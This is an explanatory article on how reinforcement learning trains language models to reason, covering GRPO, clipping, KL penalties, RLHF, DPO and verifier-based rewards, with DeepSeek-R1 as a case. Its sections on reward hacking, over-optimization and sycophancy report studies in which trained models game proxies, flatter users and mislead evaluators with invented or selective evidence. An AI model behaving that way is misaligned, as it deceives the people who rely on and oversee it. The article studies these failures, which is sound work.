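# Training language models to reason: sources of reward and exploration

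## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model answers problems, a program or another model scores the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the network's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models more helpful in conversation and better at reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and programming, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer.

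The vocabulary comes from older research on games and robots. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over what to write next. An *attempt* (also called a "rollout" or "trajectory") is one full answer sampled from the policy, including its reasoning. The *reward* is the number each attempt receives, which training is meant to increase.

### Imitation and reinforcement

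An alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model by imitation. People select good worked solutions, and training makes every token in them more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes both methods as one formula, in which each update is a coefficient multiplied by the direction that makes some text more likely. In fine-tuning, the text comes from the human-selected solutions and the coefficient is always 1, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes the text and the coefficient depends on the reward. That coefficient can be negative, so reinforcement learning can also push the model away from its own mistakes, including ones no human author would make.

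In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek argued that a model that copies human reasoning can get no better than its examples, and that copying keeps it from finding good ways of reasoning that people do not use. It therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without fine-tuning it first. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the policy produces, and human examples may help the policy produce solutions it otherwise would not. Many developers use both human examples and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, for example, trained the finished DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before its first round of reinforcement learning.

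### One training step

Most of the methods in use for reasoning repeat the same short procedure:

1. Take a problem from the training set.
2. Sample a group of attempts at it from the current policy. Sampling is random, so the attempts usually differ.
3. Score each attempt.
4. Convert the rewards into *advantages*. An attempt's advantage is how much better it scored than the model's usual attempt at that problem.
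5. Adjust the parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.
6. Limit how far this adjustment can go, then start again with the updated policy.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. Each step covered 32 questions, with a group of 16 attempts at each question, for 512 attempts per step. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.

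Step 5 rests on a single formula, the policy gradient:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is an attempt, $\theta$ are the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$ given $x$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more probable. The size of the advantage $A(y)$ sets how far to move them, and its sign determines whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one.

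Training aims to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all possible attempts of each one's probability times its reward. There are too many possible attempts to list, and a reward that comes from comparing two strings or running a program has no useful derivative. The formula avoids both problems because the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the average reward is therefore also an average, over attempts that the policy samples, of the reward times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A few samples are enough to estimate it, and the estimate uses only the reward's value, not its derivative.

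Using an advantage in place of the raw reward does not change this average. Probabilities always sum to 1, so subtracting the same baseline from every reward adds a term whose average is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, explains that the baseline reduces noise, since the raw estimate varies widely from one batch to the next when rewards are only 0 or 1 and there are few samples.

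The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. As Eric Jang points out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (2026), the usual method gives the full answer one score and applies the resulting advantage to every token in it. This is crude because good and bad steps in the same answer are treated alike. If a correct solution contains unnecessary steps, those steps become more probable too, and if a mistake after nine correct steps makes the answer wrong, all ten steps become less probable. Training separates good steps from bad ones only over many attempts, because good steps appear more often in the attempts that succeed.

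### GRPO's advantage, with numbers

To compute an advantage, one needs an estimate of the model's usual score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for games and simulated robots, normally gets this from a value function, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. For a language model the second network is typically about as large as the first, and it has to make a prediction at every token although the reward arrives only at the end. DeepSeek's answer in *DeepSeekMath* was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

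$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in its group.

Suppose the policy makes 8 attempts at a problem and gets 2 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the update shifts probability from the wrong attempts toward the right ones.

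With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct attempt's advantage is simply the square root of the number wrong divided by the number right, a relation given in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026). That work scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, which makes no difference, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. For groups of 8 the values are:

| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
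|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success on a hard problem has a large effect on the update, and so does a lone failure on an easy one. In the first and last rows, where the 8 attempts are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, however much computation the attempts used.

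Often, the attempts in a group are all correct or all incorrect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the problem and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. With 8 attempts per group, this happens in fewer than 1 in 100 groups at a success rate of 50%, and in about 85 in 100 at a success rate of 2%, nearly always because every attempt failed. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups. The version that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect attempt.

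### Limiting the change

Generating attempts is slow, so developers sample many at once and use them for several updates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches, one for each update. By the second batch, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the attempts, and the more it changes, the less reliably the advantages indicate how to update it.

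PPO's remedy, which GRPO keeps, is *clipping*. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it, and then maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Schulman and colleagues suggested $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote it. If its attempt has a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the probability passes 0.36; if the advantage is negative, it stops rising once the probability falls below 0.24. Because of the minimum in the objective, clipping applies only in the direction the advantage favors, so if an earlier update moved a token the wrong way, the full gradient remains to bring it back. Clipping removes the incentive to go further, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control,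 and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, but it sets no hard limit on the ratio, and updates meant for other tokens can still carry a probability past these thresholds. The value of $\varepsilon$ also varies widely. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, it was 10, which lets a token become eleven times as probable before clipping begins. DeepSeek chose a high value because a low one cuts off the gradient for many tokens, though it warned that a high one can make training unstable.

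Clipping compares the policy with itself a few updates earlier, so it does little against slow drift over thousands of steps. The *KL penalty* addresses that. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of it from the objective:

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

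The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty matters most when the reward comes from another network, because a policy that drifts far enough can find text that the network scores higher than it deserves. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 0.001, and its developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy was much less constrained. Many reasoning projects now leave out the penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Reasoning Curriculum* did so to encourage exploration, since the penalty also discourages new and better ways of solving a problem.

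### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy used in training. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

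Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for a clean attic and nothing for the other rooms. A robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while one that cleans only the bedroom and kitchen gets 0 and is worth 2. Training on the proxy could therefore replace the better robot with the worse one. If the proxy also gives 1 for the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though it still gives nothing for the kitchen.

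Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is safe from hacking only if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score. Their definition is strict because a proxy counts as hackable if any change in policy would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, even if training never finds that change. When training language models, such changes can be easy to find. For example, a checker that evaluates only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

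### Measuring success over several attempts

One measure recurs throughout research on reasoning. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%. Its pass@64 is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73%.

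In practice nobody knows $p$, and putting an estimate into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average, because the curve bends. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore proposed sampling $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing the chance that a random selection of $k$ from the $n$ includes a correct one:

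$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct attempts out of 200, the estimator gives 79% for $k = 64$, against 73% from the simple formula. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimator still needs independent attempts. It also applies to only one problem at a time. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, which can differ sharply from the value calculated from the average success rate. If a model solves one problem 4% of the time and another never, its average success rate is 2%, for which the simple formula gives 73%, but its average pass@64 is about 46%.

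Using pass@k to measure practical performance also assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt. For a user who sees only one answer, the relevant measure is pass@1. Researchers nonetheless use large values of $k$ to test whether a model can solve a problem at all, and they disagree about what the results show about training.

### Three separate choices

The training step leaves three things open, and comparisons between methods often change more than one of them at once. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, make this complaint about the two best-known families. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) differ in what gives the reward, but they usually differ in their training problems as well. A third choice concerns how the attempts come about. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey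 of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, catalog dozens of methods that bear on one or another of these, and the main options are few:

- What scores the attempt? It can be a reward model, which is a network trained on human preference ratings; a verifier, which checks the attempt against a known answer, a set of tests or the rules of a formal system; a grader, which is a model that judges steps, proofs or open-ended answers; or the policy's own confidence or agreement with itself.
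- Where do the problems come from? Developers can select them from existing collections, have a program or a strong model write new ones, or let the policy set its own, as in self-play.
- What makes the attempts differ? Random sampling does some of the work. Developers can add to it by rewarding high entropy (choices spread over many continuations), by paying extra for unfamiliar solutions, or by using tree search, which explores several continuations from the same partial solution.

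The choices constrain one another. A verifier that compares final answers needs problems with known answers that a program can recognize. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) observes that this favors easily checked mathematics and code. A reward model can score answers to almost any problem, but Aggarwal and colleagues consider it prone to reward hacking because it gives a score without first reasoning about the answer. Harder problems also require more varied attempts before one succeeds and GRPO has anything to compare.

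## Rewards from human preference ratings

Many requests have no correct answer to check against. Someone who wants travel advice or a cover letter wants a good reply, and people find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to give either one a mark. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a reward out of such choices:

1. Sample two or more answers to each of a large set of prompts.
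2. Show people the answers in pairs and record which one they prefer.
3. Train a reward model to predict their choices.
4. Train the policy to raise the reward model's scores, usually with a KL penalty.

The raters' work ends with step 2. The reward model can then score any number of new attempts, including kinds of answers that no rater saw. This makes the method affordable but also causes its main weakness.

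Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked out the approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked people to compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach to train its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

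### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts the numbers for two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, this loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the two scores is 2.7 times as strong.

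Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 means only that a response is better than one scoring 2 on the same prompt, not that it is correct or even good.

If every attempt at a reasoning problem in a GRPO group is wrong, a verifier gives them all 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update, but a reward model still ranks them. Suppose four wrong attempts score 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the top-scoring wrong answer more probable. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update helps if the top-scoring attempt came closest to a solution, but does harm if that attempt was only the most convincing.

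### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. It relies on a known solution to the KL-penalized objective. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best possible policy takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

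$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, which both answers in a pair share, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO puts the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy so that the formula better predicts the raters' choices. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6. The implied score gap is then 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, which the formula converts to a 73% chance of the choice the rater made.

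DPO is simpler and takes less compute because it needs neither a second network nor new attempts during training. In its original form, however, it learns only from a fixed set of answers, so the policy gets no feedback on its own new answers. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. GRPO usually scored about 5 points higher than DPO, averaged over seven benchmarks, and 1 to 3 points higher than PPO.

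### Chat prompts against math prompts

Nothing in this procedure refers to correctness, so it is not obvious that it should make a model reason better. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, several times with the same PPO settings, varying only the prompts and the reward. Each run used 5,000 prompts and 60 iterations, with one attempt per prompt, no KL penalty and a limit of 3,072 tokens per attempt.

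The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering), and open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier or from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model that scores a whole answer without a reference answer.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
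| Base model, no training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Math, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems. AIME is a harder American math contest, and the scores here are averages over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length.

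A model trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 0.6 points (three problems) lower on MATH500 than one trained on math prompts with a verifier, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. It scored 2.6 points lower on AIME and 31.3 points higher on AlpacaEval. A model-based classification of the mistakes on MATH500 suggests that the gain came from better reasoning. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0% with chat training and 19.6% with math training, while badly formatted answers were rare throughout.

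Conversational performance depended on both the prompts and the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised AlpacaEval scores by 4.4 points on math prompts and 12.7 points on web questions. The gain on math was smaller presumably because people would like most correct answers to a competition problem about equally.

The pattern held in several further checks:

- Two smaller reward models from the same Skywork family gave 78.6 and 80.0 on MATH500 after chat training. Their AlpacaEval scores were lower, at 54.0 and 53.5, but still far above any verifier run.
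- On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, chat training scored 81.0 on MATH500 against 82.4 for math training with a verifier, and was ahead on AIME, 15.7 to 13.5.
- On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from Meta that had already learned to follow instructions, MATH500 rose from 43.6 to 47.2 with chat training and 46.8 with math training. AIME stayed between 2 and 4 in every run.
- A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower AlpacaEval scores but kept the order, with 21.9 for chat training and 8.9 for math training.

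Yin and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training on the 4B model, either by mixing the prompts or by running one stage after the other:

| Combination | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts, reward model for all | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 |
| Mixed prompts, verifier for math, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 |
| Math with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 |
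| Chat with reward model, then math with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 |

Training with the verifier first gave the best mathematics scores of any 4B run, though two-stage runs also get twice as much training as single-stage runs.

### How far the result reaches

Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model efficiently improves both conversation and reasoning. Their data support this for small models and short runs, but there are three reasons not to extend the conclusion to the long training runs behind strong reasoning models.

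Rerunning one configuration with a new random seed changed its MATH500 score by 2.0 points and its AIME score by 1.5. The 0.6-point gap on MATH500 is therefore within the noise, and the verifier's 2.6-point lead on AIME is suggestive at best.

The speed of the gains is a more serious problem. MATH500 rose from 71.6 to 77.2 after one pass through the chat prompts, which took only four iterations, and the final score was 79.2. Four iterations on mostly non-mathematical prompts can hardly teach much mathematics. More likely, the base model could already solve these problems and training made it do so more consistently. (Not all training has this effect, since fine-tuning on 5,000 worked math solutions lowered the score to 65.8.) If so, the experiment compares two ways of bringing out existing skill, and the difference between a verifier and a reward model might appear only after training has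 fully brought out that skill, in runs as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may itself encode correctness. It is built on a capable language model, and people who compare two solutions often prefer the correct one, so it may act as a rough verifier on problems within its ability. The smaller reward models were trained on the same preference data, so results with them do not show whether other ratings would work as well.

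Aggarwal and colleagues gave the same 8B reward model a harder test. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 math problems with easily checked answers. Qwen3-1.7B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so the easy gains were probably gone. Its average score over five contests rose from 35.2 to 37.3 with the reward model and to 39.6 with a rule-based verifier. Nearly all of the reward model's gain came from one contest, the 2024 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, where the score rose from 23.3 to 33.3. Over the other four, the average rose from 38.2 to 38.3 with the reward model and to 42.9 with the verifier.

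The verifier lost this advantage on problems whose answers are hard for a program to compare. Training with it reached 35.7, and training with the reward model reached 36.0, neither much above the starting point. The choice of reward model mattered more, as using another public one, Athene-RM-8B, lowered the average to 29.8. All these runs used math prompts. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained the model on chat prompts, but they evaluated those runs on conversation, so they did not retest whether chat training improves mathematics. Their math runs suggest that a preference reward does little to improve the mathematics of a model that is already well trained.

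### Reasoning before a rated answer

The answers in Yin and colleagues' experiments were fairly short. Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether preference ratings can also train a model to reason at length before replying. In their method, the policy writes a plan and then a reply, and the reward model scores only the reply. The plans still improve, because those that lead to well-rated replies become more probable. When the reward model scored the plan as well, the average benchmark score fell from 42.1 to 36.4.

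They first fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 examples to teach it the format, then trained it with GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests. For each model that planned, they trained a twin that did not. Planning improved conversation, raising the AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 45.6 to 58.7. People agreed with the automatic judges in a small blind test on 50 requests, where a related model that planned won 62% of comparisons with its twin.

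For mathematics the picture was different. The most informative experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, and compared chat prompts scored by a reward model, math prompts scored by a verifier, and an equal mixture:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500, no planning | MATH-500, planning | AlpacaEval 2, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 13.0 | 18.8 | 29.7 |
| + chat prompts | 18.8 | 19.4 | 52.3 |
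| + chat and math prompts | 21.4 | 24.0 | 39.0 |
| + math prompts | 21.5 | 24.7 | 28.5 |

Without planning, chat training produced about two thirds of the gain from math training, which roughly agrees with Yin and colleagues. With planning, chat training added 0.6 points and math training added 5.9. Current models solve hard problems by reasoning at length, so this is evidence against relying on preference ratings to improve that reasoning. The result comes from one model and training runs of 120 steps.

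Whether the training improved math performance also depends on the starting point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally scored 74.6 on MATH-500. Fine-tuning it to plan lowered the score to 62.6, and reinforcement learning on chat prompts then raised it to 65.0, still almost 10 points below the original.

### Over-optimization

A reward model approximates human preferences from a limited number of choices people made between answers. Training a language model to raise its reward improves the answers at first, but past some point the reward keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this *over-optimization*, and it is the usual form of reward hacking when the reward is learned.

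Tracking true quality with human raters takes an enormous number of ratings. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. The gold model chose between answers, other reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers optimized against those imitations while watching the gold score. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

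$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the imitation reward model and how much data it was trained on. For illustration, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, then falls to 0.98 at a divergence of 25 and to zero at about 55.

Leaving out the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that describes overoptimization with a reward model also fits DPO and related methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting the objective for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

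What the 2022 experiment left unclear was how much the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. In their simplified model, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. The reasoning is that picking the best of many random candidates brings slowly diminishing returns, and that comparisons can identify good answers only among those they cover. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimization has no more information to draw on. The returns to data are also meager. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

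The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on the labels. The best achievable gold score grew about as slowly as predicted, even when noise flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, however, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990 of the variance, against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments also selected among or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and no human raters took part. It is still useful advice that a KL limit should depend on how much preference data the reward model was trained on, and that ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

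### What it looks like, and what raters miss

The best-known side effect of preference training is longer answers. Bhaskar and colleagues measured several others by comparing replies before and after training. Replies from the Llama-3.1-8B models grew by about 170 words with or without planning. Training added almost 7 bullet points per reply without planning and 3 with it. Subtler habits increased more with planning. The share of replies in which the model praised its own answer (for instance as "comprehensive") rose by 22 percentage points with planning and 11 without. The share that closed with a question inviting the user to continue rose by 23 points with planning and 18 without.

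They also planted a flaw in the reward, a bonus for any reply that contained the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of replies from the planning model and 19% of those from its twin. By step 100, both rates were above 94%.

A larger reward model or more data can reduce such errors, but some faults are in the ratings themselves. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user's mistaken belief to a correct one, so a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would sometimes reward flattery too.

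In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge, within a few minutes, whether a model's answers were right. RLHF made the model better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. Some of the trained model's answers defended a wrong conclusion with invented or selectively chosen evidence. This is the most worrying failure for reasoning, because neither the reward nor a quick human check reveals it.

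### When to use ratings

Human ratings are the right choice when the goal is a reader's judgment, or close to it, and raters can tell good answers from bad in the time they have. Advice, tone, explanation and most writing meet both conditions. Raters often don't have enough time to judge long derivations and large programs, so a verifier is safer for these tasks when the answer can be checked automatically. When it can't, developers can have a grader apply written criteria. A model that needs both kinds of skill can be trained with both ratings and a verifier, and the results of Yin and colleagues favor starting with the verifier if mathematics has priority.

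Anyone who trains a model on human ratings should keep collecting new ones during training. If the reward model's score is still rising but the new human ratings have stopped improving, training has passed the point where it improves the answers. The new raters need enough time, and preferably reference answers, or they will miss the same errors as the original raters.

Human preference ratings are a poor source of reward for some parts of even ordinary conversation. IFEval is a benchmark of simple instructions that a program can check, such as "do not use commas". When Bhaskar and colleagues applied preference training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its IFEval score fell from 75.6 to 61.2 without planning and to 57.1 with planning. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which has difficulty telling whether a reply obeyed such an instruction.

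## Rewards from answers a program can check

Preference ratings record what people like. For many problems in mathematics and programming, developers can use a verifier instead. Most verifiers return 1 or 0, and there are three main kinds:

- An answer checker needs a stored correct answer for every problem. The model puts its final answer in a marked place, such as a box, and the checker extracts it, tidies the notation and compares it with the stored one. The simplest checkers compare characters, while better ones use algebra software to recognize that 1/2 equals 0.5.
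- A test suite runs the model's code on inputs with known outputs. For a bug fix, it usually includes tests that failed before the original programmers' repair and passed after it.
- A proof checker reads a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from fixed rules of logic, and accepts it only if every step does.

The proof checker examines the reasoning itself, while the other two check only the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, explains that program checks are appealing because they give the same attempt the same score every time, almost instantly and at almost no cost.

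### Fine-tuning on correct attempts

The simplest way to use a verifier is to keep the attempts that pass and imitate them. Zelikman and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave the best-known early version:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it solve many problems step by step.
2. Keep the attempts that reach the correct answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, reveal the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it.
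4. Fine-tune on everything kept, then repeat.

The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes the gains as comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. Singh and colleagues published a simpler variant, ReST-EM, which drops the third step and samples many attempts at each problem.

The method works only if the model already solves some of the problems. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, succeeded too rarely to improve, even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions are too easy to get right by chance. Half of all guesses are correct, so poor reasoning gets into the training data.

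Because this kind of fine-tuning discards wrong attempts, the model learns nothing from its mistakes, and easy problems supply more training examples than hard ones. A problem solved in 7 of 8 attempts supplies seven examples, while a problem solved in 1 of 8 supplies one. GRPO gives the correct attempts the same total weight in both cases (7 × 0.38 and 1 × 2.65). Fine-tuning on correct attempts is still used as one stage of larger training programs, including the two described next.

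### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy, checked by an answer checker or a test suite, and to putting the reasoning between designated markers. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. DeepSeek left out reward models because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. It also tried tree search, without success.

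Over the 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to 23. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew steadily longer, reaching thousands of tokens, although length was not part of the reward. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

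Some of this came from the base model's training data. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the data included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could therefore select from plausible solutions that the base model could already generate.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and training only on checkable problems had left it weak at writing and open-ended questions. The finished DeepSeek-R1 went through four stages to fix this:

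| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on readable reasoning | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiers and reward models | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

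Codeforces is a programming-contest site. About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were the model's own correct attempts at reasoning problems, which applies the STaR idea on a large scale.

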